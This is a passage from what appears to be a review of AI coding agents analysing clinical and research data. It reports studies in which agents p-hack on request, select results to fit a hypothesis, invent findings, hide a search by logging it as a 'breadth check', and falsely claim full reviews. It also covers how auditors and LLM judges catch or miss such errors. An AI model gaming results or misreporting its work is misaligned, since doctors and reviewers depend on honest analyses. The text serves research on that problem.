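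Much of the variation also depended on the model. 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio. Someone who ran only Opus would have concluded that there was just one reasonable way to measure efficiency. Repeating a run with the same model can therefore fail to reveal that there was a choice of method, just as it can fail to reveal an error like the missing eyes in the Moorfields study.

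### What narrowed the spread

After the first round, two AI reviewers sent each agent written comments, and the agent revised its work. Many agents made substantial changes, and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point per year. But the spread of estimates hardly changed, because the agents received different criticisms and moved their estimates in different directions.

In the next round, every agent saw the five reports that the AI reviewers rated highest, which had a much larger effect. Compared with the first round, the interquartile range fell by 98% for the quoted spread, 80% for price impact and 43% for the realized spread. But it rose by 78% for volatility, and it more than doubled for market efficiency because the top reports used a form of the variance ratio that other agents copied inconsistently.

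The five examples used different measures of trading volume, and 91% of the agents switched measures. Of these, 78 switched from dollars to shares and 41 from shares to dollars. The spread was the same afterward as before.

Gao and Xiao interpret this as imitation. The volume results support them, since agents that understood why they had chosen a measure would have had little reason to swap. Agreement among agents that have seen the same examples is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right. Hospitals that want consistent analyses would do better to define each variable in the question, as the instructions did for the quoted spread.

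### Steering an agent toward a conclusion

Bertran and colleagues deliberately varied the prompt. They used three datasets to ask whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether Americans who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Four language models from 2025 analysed each dataset under five personas. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The other two looked for evidence to support the hypothesis, one more aggressively than the other.

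This produced 4,946 runs. In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results or recalled the published finding instead of analysing the data, so the team had another agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the full log of each run. The auditing agent passed 3,303 runs (67%). The prompt fixed the estimand, so the agents could not disagree simply because some calculated an odds ratio and others a risk difference.

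Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive, and on all three questions independent runs often reached opposite verdicts. If 70% of runs support the hypothesis, for example, two randomly chosen runs will give different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A reader who sees only one report can't tell whether other runs disagreed with it.

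Runs with the persona that searched most aggressively supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the doubting persona, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, while instructing it to look for support had a much larger one. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) shows that such an instruction can also change an agent's verdict while barely changing its estimates.

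The auditor rejected more than half of the runs from the two searching personas, compared with 21 to 23% of the others. These rejections reduced the persona's effect but did not remove it. Automated auditors have since improved a great deal. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in policy research. In July 2026, one model found 99% of errors in papers with a single error each, while the best models eighteen months earlier had found about 30% of errors. But a better auditor can't fully solve this problem, because each remaining analysis may be defensible and contain no error. The evidence of steering is in the prompt and in the analyses the agent tried and left out.

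Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would p-hack, or search for a significant result, when asked. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, they gave two coding agents the data from four published papers with null results and ran 640 sessions. The agents refused some requests to p-hack but not all. A hospital therefore can't rely on the agent to refuse, and needs a record of what the user asked for.

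Political personas have less effect on some newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated an experiment in which agents with such personas estimated whether immigration reduces public support for welfare (*Inference After Coding Agents*). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found a significant reduction, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant increase. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. The shifts that Bertran and colleagues measured in 2025 models may therefore be larger than the same personas would produce today.

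Agents can also influence analysts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse observational data with a coding agent. On four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An expert who works alongside an agent therefore does not provide an independent check on its choices.

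### Reporting only the best result

Suppose an agent tests 20 unrelated hypotheses, none of which is true. Each test has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A reader who sees all 20 tests will expect about one false alarm and won't make much of a p-value of 0.03, but a reader who sees only the significant test has no reason to doubt it. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result would need a p-value below 0.0025. Readers can apply it only if they know how many tests there were.

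The chance would be lower for 20 overlapping versions of one analysis, but an agent can also search across outcomes, subgroups and follow-up periods in a single run.

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how much this matters with current models. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of the nine outcomes. Each trial had 2,000 participants, and every outcome was measured twice. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and told the agents to explore the data and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

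Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. Choosing the best of 15 independent tests would give a false alarm 54% of the time. Reaching 88% would take about 41 tests, and 98% about 76. The models are recent, and the request was an ordinary one that a busy doctor might make.

The final code would have looked fine to a reviewer. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new datasets with no effect, the programs gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, as a valid test should. The problem was that the analysis was chosen after seeing the results, which the final script does not show. Some agents themselves tried to correct for the number of tests, but this did not fix the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

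Luna did much the same with real data. In one example, Gunsilius and colleagues took data from a trial of a workplace wellness programme and shuffled the records of who had taken part, which removed any real effect. Luna found a significant result in all 34 shuffled datasets.

### Formulaic papers from open health data

The same selection can happen across a whole literature, even if every team runs just one test. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a public American dataset that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Researchers can use it to test almost any factor against almost any illness. If they tested 2,000 pairs with no real association, about 100 would be significant by chance, and each could become a paper.

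Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, found 341 NHANES papers from the previous decade that link a single factor to a single condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Some of the papers used only certain years or subgroups of the survey without a clear reason. When the team corrected 28 results on depression for multiple testing, only 13 remained significant.

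Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced papers, contributed to the growth. The counts can't show which papers used AI, and language models did not create the incentive to publish. But agents make such papers much easier to produce, because they can run the analysis as well as write the text.

MIMIC-IV has the same weakness, because many studies reuse the records of one hospital. Researchers can correct for their own tests, but nobody knows how many unpublished analyses other people have run on those patients.

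### Correcting for an agent's search

An agent's search is easier to study than a human's because researchers can restart the agent and see what it does with slightly different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the reported p-value:

1. Save the agent's final analysis and its p-value, p.
2. Draw many smaller samples from the data and run the saved analysis on each. Call a sample favourable if its p-value is no larger than p.
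3. Restart the agent on favourable and unfavourable samples, with the same prompt and no memory of the first run.
4. Count how often it chooses the same analysis again. Let f be the share among favourable samples and g the share among unfavourable ones.

The corrected p-value is

pf / (pf + (1 − p)g)

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good, f equals g and the p-value stays the same. If it chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, the p-value rises.

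In one test, Luna reported that countries with more immigrants had less public support for helping the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. It had tried six outcomes and chosen the one with the clearest negative estimate, but logged the search as a "breadth check". When restarted, it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The correction raised the p-value to 0.030, which is still significant.

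In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false alarms from 98% to 5.1%. But when the programme did raise employment, by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. Choosing the test in advance is therefore better when researchers already know their question.

The correction needs hundreds of restarts for each finding. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without seeing the results. If a doctor reads the first report, asks for a different age group and reports the second answer, restarting the agent will not reveal how the doctor influenced which result was reported.

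### How much of this applies to clinical data

Most of the experiments used football matches, elections, stock prices or surveys, so their percentages do not predict how often agents will disagree about a drug. Gao and Xiao studied a single fund that probably appears often in models' training data, and their results might differ for a rare disease.

The same causes of disagreement apply to clinical data. A vague term such as "antibiotic use" has several defensible meanings, models tend to use certain methods, and the arithmetic of multiple testing is the same for any kind of data. Clinical studies may leave agents more to choose, because they involve cohorts, time zero and confounders as well as outcomes and models, though a detailed protocol can remove many of these choices. Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Gao and Xiao's on hospital records, although MIMIC-IV would make it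 fairly easy.

### Would it help to show every result?

Bertran and colleagues argue that the technology behind the problem can also help solve it. A team can run an analysis 100 times and publish all the estimates, so that readers see how much the answer depends on the method. This used to take much more work. Gao and Xiao cite an estimate of 27 person-years for the 164 human teams, whereas their own agents took a median of 53 minutes and cost $3.17 each in the first round.

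Repeated analysis can also test how completely a published method is described. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written description of one human team's football analysis and let them decide whatever it left out. The results clustered around the team's original estimate, so the description had specified the choices that mattered to the result.

This is a good argument for running more than one analysis, but the spread of agents' results is a limited measure of uncertainty, partly because it includes only methods that the agents think of. In the earlier finance experiment, 58% of the human teams calculated changes from one period to the next, while none of the 150 agents did. The teams and the agents had different data and mostly different questions, but the absence of this method among the agents suggests that agents consider a narrower range of methods than people do.

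The median estimate can also be meaningless when agents answer different questions. For trading volume, the median was growth of 5.84% a year because most of the agents happened to measure dollars. If 16 of them had counted shares instead, the median would have been negative.

A narrow spread also does not mean that the answer is right. The Spanish team's four hydroxychloroquine models agreed closely too, but they showed a benefit that the randomised trials did not find. A team that runs 300 analyses can still publish only the 100 most convenient and present them as the full range.

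Repeated runs are probably most useful for finding gaps in the plan before the real analysis, as Gao and Xiao suggest. A hospital could shuffle the treatment labels among its patients to hide the real result, then give the data and the draft plan to 50 agents. This would cost about $160 at the price in the finance experiment. Shuffling also removes confounding, so the team should compare the agents' cohorts, definitions and model formulas as well as their estimates, and add detail to the plan wherever the agents differ.

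### What to register in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before the analysis begins. This lets readers tell a planned test from one chosen because of its result. For a study run by an agent, the team should register the estimand, time zero and the full statistical analysis plan, and state how many hypotheses it will test and what result would count as support.

Agents require some further entries:

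- the model and its version, the harness and the full prompt, which Bertran and colleagues say researchers should disclose just as they disclose code and data;
- the number of runs, and whether the main result will come from the first completed run or a fixed way of combining them;
- the rules for discarding a run, such as a crash or a failed audit, written so that they don't depend on the estimate;
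- a commitment to keep the logs of every run, including the discarded ones.

The plan can still allow exploration. If an agent notices an unexpected pattern worth studying, the report can present it as a hypothesis for a later study. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that fixing every detail in advance would give up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

Registering an analysis plan is less convincing when the data are public, because a team can explore a database such as MIMIC-IV first and register the plan afterwards. The agent's model may also have been trained on dozens of papers about the same patients. A promising result from such a database therefore needs to be tested, using code fixed beforehand, on records that neither the team nor the agent has used, preferably from another hospital.

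## Claims that go beyond the results

An agent can register its plan, follow it exactly and still write a conclusion that its results do not support. Checking the code and the numbers won't expose this error, because both may be correct.

### What one hazard ratio supports

Suppose an agent compares intensive-care patients at one hospital who did and did not receive a drug. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the hazard ratio for death in hospital is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 1.03. That result supports a sentence such as "After adjustment for age, sex and severity, patients who received the drug died in hospital at an estimated 15% lower rate, but the data are compatible with anything from a 30% lower rate to a 3% higher one."

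It does not support any of these:

- "The drug reduces the death rate by 15%." Doctors chose who got the drug, so the difference may come from their reasons. The interval also includes 1, so chance alone could explain it.
- "The drug has no effect on mortality." The p-value is about 0.10, so the study did not establish a difference, but a 30% reduction is still inside the interval and would matter a great deal to patients.
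- "Patients who received the drug lived longer." The study counted only deaths in hospital. Someone who left for a hospice and died two days later counts as a survivor.

The first two claims contradict each other, yet an agent could write either from the same row of the same table.

### Forms of overclaiming

| Form | What the agent did or found | What the report claims |
|---|---|---|
| Causal wording for an association | Treated patients died at a lower rate | The drug prevents deaths |
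| Proxy reported as the real outcome | Fewer deaths in hospital | Better long-term survival |
| Subgroup result stated as general | Lower mortality in patients over 75 | Lower mortality in all patients |
| Invented finding | Never analysed kidney failure | Kidney failure was less common |
| Analysis left out | Ran four models, one of them significant | Reports only the significant model |

Causal wording is hard to avoid because readers usually want to know about causes. A doctor, for example, asks whether to give a drug rather than whether it is associated with survival. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that requests for practical advice made language models substantially less cautious about causal claims.

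When an agent reports a subgroup's result as if it applied to all patients, the error is easy to miss because the number itself is correct. Suppose the hazard ratio in the same study is 0.72 (0.53 to 0.98) for patients over 75 and 0.95 (0.74 to 1.21) for everyone else. Only the first interval excludes 1, so an agent may report just that result, writing that the drug "was associated with lower mortality" and leaving out the age limit. Even "the drug works better in older patients" would go too far, because the ratio between the two hazard ratios is 0.76, with an interval of 0.51 to 1.13, so the drug's effect may not differ between the age groups.

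Agents seem to invent results less often than they overclaim or omit limitations. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers eight models on 100 research tasks and lists 625 cases of overclaiming, 498 of omitted limitations and 125 of invented results. Two of the models invented results only three times each but overclaimed 77 and 86 times.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that agents had written about computing and the physical sciences. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In a clinical report, the same error would present the hazard ratio for patients over 75 as the result for the whole cohort. A program that only searched the files for each number accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers in these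 papers.

A report can mislead by leaving out failed or repeated analyses, even when every sentence in it is true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a test in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 research-agent systems, found that 67% disclosed the number of attempts and how they chose the one to report. Disclosure may not help much if it is buried in an appendix. The checklist in *RIDAR* (2026) covers whether unfavourable results, including runs that stopped early, appear in the abstract or headline.

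### Why fluent reports hide errors

An agent writes equally smooth prose about correct and wrong results, so readers can't treat careless writing as a sign of careless analysis, as they sometimes can with a paper by a human. It can also supply a plausible explanation for almost any number. When one of the eye-disease runs by Wu and colleagues produced a hazard ratio in the wrong direction, the agent called the finding paradoxical instead of looking for a bug.

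An agent's final report is also an unreliable account of its work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. They then compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, and every set was short enough for the models to read in full.

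Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed deliberately planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. The tasks were not clinical, but an agent that writes "we reviewed all 400 discharge summaries" is making the same kind of claim, and readers cannot tell from the sentence whether it is true.

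Rerunning the code catches only some of these problems. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories produced by research agents and found at least one mismatch between the code and the claims in 28. In eight of those 28, the reported numbers could be reproduced even though the code did not do what the text described. A reviewer who reruns an analysis and gets the same hazard ratio therefore can't assume that the code ran the analysis described in the text.

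### The same estimates, a different verdict

An agent can reach a different conclusion without changing its estimates much. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026; also titled *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*) measured estimates and conclusions separately. It used a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data, which was whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits.

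The agents were Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each had to write a plan, carry it out, and choose one of three verdicts: support for the hypothesis, lack of support, or not testable. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent 20 times under each of three prompts:

- A neutral prompt described the data and the task.
- A belief prompt added that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws.
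- A selection prompt told the agent to try defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align" with the hypothesis.

With the neutral prompt, the agents' estimates were broadly similar to those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. In all three groups, most confidence intervals included zero (58.5% for the human teams, 76.8% for Claude Code and 60.8% for Codex). Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams.

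The belief prompt changed some of the agents' methods but had no detectable effect on their average estimates, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Human teams with anti-immigration views did differ slightly from neutral teams, at −0.013 and −0.001. The selection prompt had a large effect, but only on one agent's verdicts:

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that reported support | Codex runs that reported support |
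|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Selection | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Under the selection prompt, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. This small change is not surprising, because the prompt asked the agent to select from its results. But someone who read only the conclusions would have seen nearly unanimous support for the hypothesis, even though the full set of estimates was mostly null.

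Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans set a rule in advance for what would count as support, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. None of those 11 runs reported support. With the selection prompt, only eight plans had such a rule, and at least ten of the 12 runs without one reported support.

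Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, however. Of the 20 runs, 18 reported support, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. One run made up a new rule afterwards and declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. Writing a rule into the plan is not enough if the agent can ignore it later. It would be safer for the user to write the rule and a fixed program to apply it.

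The experiment covers one question and two agents, and Codex largely resisted the instruction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to clinical studies. There was also a gap between results and conclusions among the original 73 human teams, where the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Those teams received no selection prompt, so it is unclear whether people would have resisted it better than Claude Code did.

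### How ProCARE ties each claim to an output

ProCARE, the four-stage system from Fan and colleagues that records table links and time anchors before writing code, also restricts which claims can appear in the final report.

To profile the data, a program reads the tables and records their columns, links, dates and missing values. ProCARE then matches the columns to medical concepts and checks whether the units and values make sense. A column that fails these checks can still appear in a summary of missing data, but it can't serve as an outcome. In the liver-cancer records that Fan and colleagues used, one column for the date of death was 99.5% blank, so it couldn't be used as the main measure of survival.

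A language model turns the research question into a structured study specification. Each entry has to be of a permitted kind, so a column without dates can't define time zero. The specification covers the design, the unit of analysis, the table links, the role of each variable and the statistical method. It also includes a claim policy, which lists the kinds of claim the study may make. For a study of cancer recurrence after surgery, the policy allows descriptions and associations with stated limitations but blocks causal claims. A program rejects any specification that names a column that doesn't exist or gives a variable a role that the profile doesn't support.

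The agent writes the code and the harness runs it. Fixed checks look for repeated rows, impossible date orders, departures from the specified method and missing output files. If a check fails, the agent receives the location of the problem and a list of permitted repairs.

ProCARE requires a certificate for every factual claim in its report. The certificate links the claim to an output file, the code that produced the file, the relevant part of the specification, and the columns in the profile, and it lists any assumptions behind the claim. If a link is missing, or the wording is stronger than the claim policy allows, ProCARE removes the claim or rewrites it as a limitation.

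The liver-cancer records include tables for the details of side effects, but those tables have no valid entries. An agent that counted the rows would find zero serious side effects and might report that patients tolerated the treatment well. ProCARE's policy blocks that claim, and the report has to state that the data are missing.

### Results on 36 liver-cancer tasks

The records cover 1,295 patients at one medical centre. Fan and colleagues wrote 12 research questions about the cohort, use of health services, safety and effectiveness, and phrased each at three levels of detail, for a total of 36 tasks. ProCARE and the direct Gemini runs used Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Codex used GPT-5.3-Codex.

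| System | Code ran | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 13% | 27% |
| Claude Code | 86% | 16% |
| Codex | 89% | 14% |
| ProCARE | 92% | 6% |

Part of ProCARE's advantage could come from having better information about the data. To test this, Fan and colleagues gave some of the other systems the data profile and templates for the output files. Some also received error messages and three chances to fix their work.

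| System with added support | Code ran | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with repairs | 74% | 13% |
| ToolLLM, with repairs | 68% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, profile and templates only | 66% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with repairs | 79% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a study specification | 70% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a file linking claims to evidence | 63% | 11% |

The support roughly halved the rates of unsupported claims for ReAct and ToolLLM, two older general-purpose agent designs, from 24% and 33%. The last row may be the most useful for a hospital that doesn't want to build something like ProCARE. The rate fell from 20% to 11% when the model had to list the evidence for each claim, even though no program blocked claims that lacked evidence.

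Claude Code and Codex, the strongest competitors, did not get the data profile. The difference between 14% and 6% therefore reflects the benefits of both the profile and the certificates, and Codex might have come closer with the same profile.

Fan and colleagues also removed one part of ProCARE at a time:

| Part removed | Code ran | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 6% |
| Data profile | 18% | 28% |
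| Study specification | 34% | 22% |
| Repair after failed checks | 69% | 13% |
| Claim certificates | 92% | 26% |
| Ordering of report sections by what they depend on | 92% | 11% |

Without certificates, the code ran just as often, but the share of unsupported claims rose to 26%, higher than Claude Code's. ProCARE made fewer unsupported claims when given more detailed instructions. Its rate was 9% when the prompt gave only a goal and 3% when the prompt specified the variables and method.

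The results were weaker on three public datasets, which covered diabetes admissions, the NHANES health survey and liver-cancer metadata. ProCARE's code ran in only 58 to 64% of tasks, compared with 52 to 60% for Claude Code. Its share of unsupported claims stayed fairly low, at 7 to 9%, compared with 12 to 15% for Claude Code. So the claim checks seem to have transferred better than the coding. But each dataset had only six tasks, and 64% of six is not a whole number, so the figures presumably average several runs.

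### Objections to the 6% figure

Fan and colleagues designed the scoring around the same ideas as ProCARE. A claim counts as supported if it traces back to an output, the code and the profile, and ProCARE's certificates record these links. For the other systems, a checker had to reconstruct the links from the files the agent left behind. If the checker missed a link, it could have counted a sound claim as unsupported.

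A checker can miss numbers that have a valid source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a cautious checker for numbers in agents' papers, and when it certified a number, people agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But among the numbers it could not certify, people traced 72% to the right source in one sample and 57% in another. If the ProCARE checker also misses such numbers, it has overstated the other systems' error rates more than ProCARE's own.

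The published figures also don't account for every claim. For Claude Code, the checker linked 66% of claims to evidence and counted 16% as unsupported, which leaves 18% in neither group. For ProCARE, 4% are in neither group. Counting all of these claims as unsupported would raise the unsupported rate to 34% for Claude Code and 10% for ProCARE, which would still favour ProCARE.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions reduce but don't remove this dependence on their own definitions. They also had three clinicians and two data specialists review the work without knowing which system had produced it. The experts' ratings correlated well with the automated scores for the specification, code, figures and scientific language (0.71 to 0.82), but this comparison didn't cover the share of unsupported claims. The 612 ratings amount to one set of files per task, so they can't confirm that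 ProCARE's reports were better than Codex's on the same tasks.

Both lead authors and one other team member list an affiliation with a company, Shanghai Hengfang Health Technology. The same team also built the system, the tasks and the scoring. This does not show that the results are wrong, but an independent test would be more useful than further results from the developers. Fan and colleagues say the public release includes the de-identified patient records and the scoring scripts, which should make such a test practical.

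A more basic problem is that a claim can have a valid certificate and still mislead. If the data profile wrongly labels prescriptions as doses given, every claim about treatment will trace back to the wrong column. Fan and colleagues also state that a successful run does not establish that the analysis adequately controlled for confounding.

The Spanish hydroxychloroquine study would probably have passed ProCARE's policy. The policy would block "hydroxychloroquine prevents deaths" but allow "treated patients had lower odds of death after adjustment for age and sex", which is true of the patients in the study. A doctor deciding what to prescribe in April 2020 could easily have taken the permitted sentence to mean that the drug prevents deaths.

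## What human reviewers need to check

Most proposals for using agents on patient data rely on a person checking the work before anyone acts on it. The argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can see what the agent did as well as what it reported.
2. The reviewer has the skill to recognise a mistake.
3. The reviewer has enough time.
4. A reviewer with access, skill and time will find the serious errors.

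If all four hold, an analysis that has passed review is reasonably safe to use. Errors can get through if any one fails, and there are reasons to doubt all four.

### Seeing more than the report

A doctor who asks an agent a question may receive only text and tables, and journals usually send peer reviewers a manuscript without the code. Readers can tell little from the numbers in a report about how the agent got them. In the eye study by Wu and colleagues, four runs that broke an instruction in the plan still produced hazard ratios close to the reference value.

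Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured how much worse an auditor performs without the record of the work. Their research system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves every query, result and version of its code, and separate "audit agents" can search this record and answer questions about it. The team altered 25 of 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, for example by changing a number, inflating an effect or deleting a limitation. They then asked an auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol which claims were wrong.

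The auditor's F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

Problems are also easier to miss when the record is badly organised. When the team tested auditors on the files of an ordinary coding agent, all three missed the deletion of a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the final model and to test it. The evidence was in the files but scattered across separate experiments. A reviewer of a clinical study therefore needs the code, the log and the output files, arranged to show which run produced each number.

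### Knowing the data

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research* (Seto, 2026) describes a mistake that a reviewer caught. Seto used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 to study a family of nitrogen-containing pollutants at the most contaminated waste sites in the United States. The agent interpreted the family's name too broadly, so Seto replaced the name with a list of 15 chemical registry numbers. Seto then ran the corrected code outside the agent and found 181 sites.

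Next, Seto asked the agent to group the sites by their pollutants. The data had one row for each combination of site, chemical and medium, such as soil or groundwater, and the agent treated every row as a separate observation. It completed the analysis and drew the figures without correcting this error. Seto spotted it because the number of sites in the groups did not match the 181 found earlier.

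A clinical agent makes the same error when it counts laboratory results as patients. Seto caught the one in the case study because an earlier, verified step had supplied the right count, and could explain it from knowing how the file was laid out. A good statistician who had never seen the file might have noticed only some odd-looking groups. We can't tell from the case study how many other errors Seto missed, because there was no answer key.

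A clinical study may need more knowledge than any one reviewer has. In *Large Language Models and AI Agents in Patient Outcomes Research*, Eid has the study's doctor check clinical plausibility, an epidemiologist check cohort design and bias, a biostatistician check code and statistical interpretation, and a data engineer check data handling. Eid works for the software company SAS and rates the company's platform as the most mature option for drug companies, but this division of labour makes sense with any software.

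Even experts may defer to the agent, as the specialists did in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down the cohort size they expect, the variables they would adjust for and the likely direction of the result before they open the report.

### One hour with a flawed paper

Queen and colleagues also tested whether people find errors. They had an agent write a paper about predicting how mutations affect proteins, then planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. They had discarded errors that were too obvious or almost impossible to find in the time available.

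Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper. Four received the paper and the code and were not allowed to use AI. The other four also received the saved record and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code only | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

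Reviewers with the audit agent found 14 times as many planted errors, but they still missed about nine in ten. If all the errors were equally hard to find and reviewers worked independently, four such reviewers would together find about a third of the errors, and it would take 23 to find 90%.

The experiment was small and changed two things at once, because the audit group had both the AI and the record. Some planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, which the other group never received. Some problems that matched no planted error may also have been real, since an agent wrote the paper.

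The exact figures probably don't carry over to clinical research. The participants were reviewing machine-learning work, and a hospital statistician might know the data better or have more than an hour. But the planted errors were all mismatches between the paper and the record. Clinical review is harder in one way, because a wrong time zero can appear consistently in the plan, the code and the report, and comparing those documents would not expose it.

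Here too, a competent person who gets a paper, some code and an instruction to look for problems probably won't find many of them in an hour. More time would help, but a long project can produce tens of thousands of lines of code, as Queen and colleagues note, so reviewers need to know where to look.

Audit agents can guide human reviewers, but the reviewers still have to judge the agents' answers. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper's number.

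### What automated judges add

Li and colleagues, who built RWE-bench, tested whether a language model could check a cohort one patient at a time. Their test set, CohortEval, has ten tasks with 140 patients each. Some patients came from cohorts that agents had built, and the team constructed others to test the model. Two medical graduate students decided which patients belonged in each cohort.

GPT-5 correctly identified 93.1% of the patients who belonged (its sensitivity) and 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity).

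Li and colleagues then used GPT-5 to screen whole cohorts. They sampled up to 100 patients from each and rejected the cohort only if GPT-5 rejected more than 80% of the sample. If 70 of 100 sampled patients did not belong, GPT-5 would reject about 67 of the 100 and the cohort would pass. That threshold is reasonable for quickly discarding hopeless cohorts, which was the team's aim, but passing is weak evidence that a cohort is good enough for a study.

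A hospital could instead have a doctor read the chart of every patient GPT-5 rejects. If 5 of 100 patients did not belong, GPT-5 would reject about 12, more than half of them wrongly, but the doctor would have to read only those 12 charts rather than all 100.

GPT-5 examines only the patients in the agent's cohort table, so it cannot find those the agent wrongly left out, whatever the threshold. It could not have found the 184 missing eyes in the Moorfields study. The agent also writes the table, so if it omits or invents a diagnosis there, GPT-5 may accept an ineligible patient.

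Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, investigated which errors LLM judges miss. The agents looked up results and placed orders in a simulated health record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models with downloadable weights then judged the originals and the copies.

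The scores below are the share of faulty runs that the judges flagged minus the share of matching correct runs that they flagged. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| What the judge received | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Answer and actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
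| Answer, actions and data returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. They did much better when they also saw the data the record system returned. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at catching values the agent had misreported.

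Those wrong values were the hardest errors to catch. Judges given all the information flagged only 49% of them on average. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a run. In nine of them, the judge wrote that the reported value contradicted the patient's record.

A program with fixed rules missed different errors than the judges did. It caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong medical codes, while a majority vote of the judges caught all the wrong codes. The program found 71% of the errors, the majority vote found 87%, and together they found 97%.

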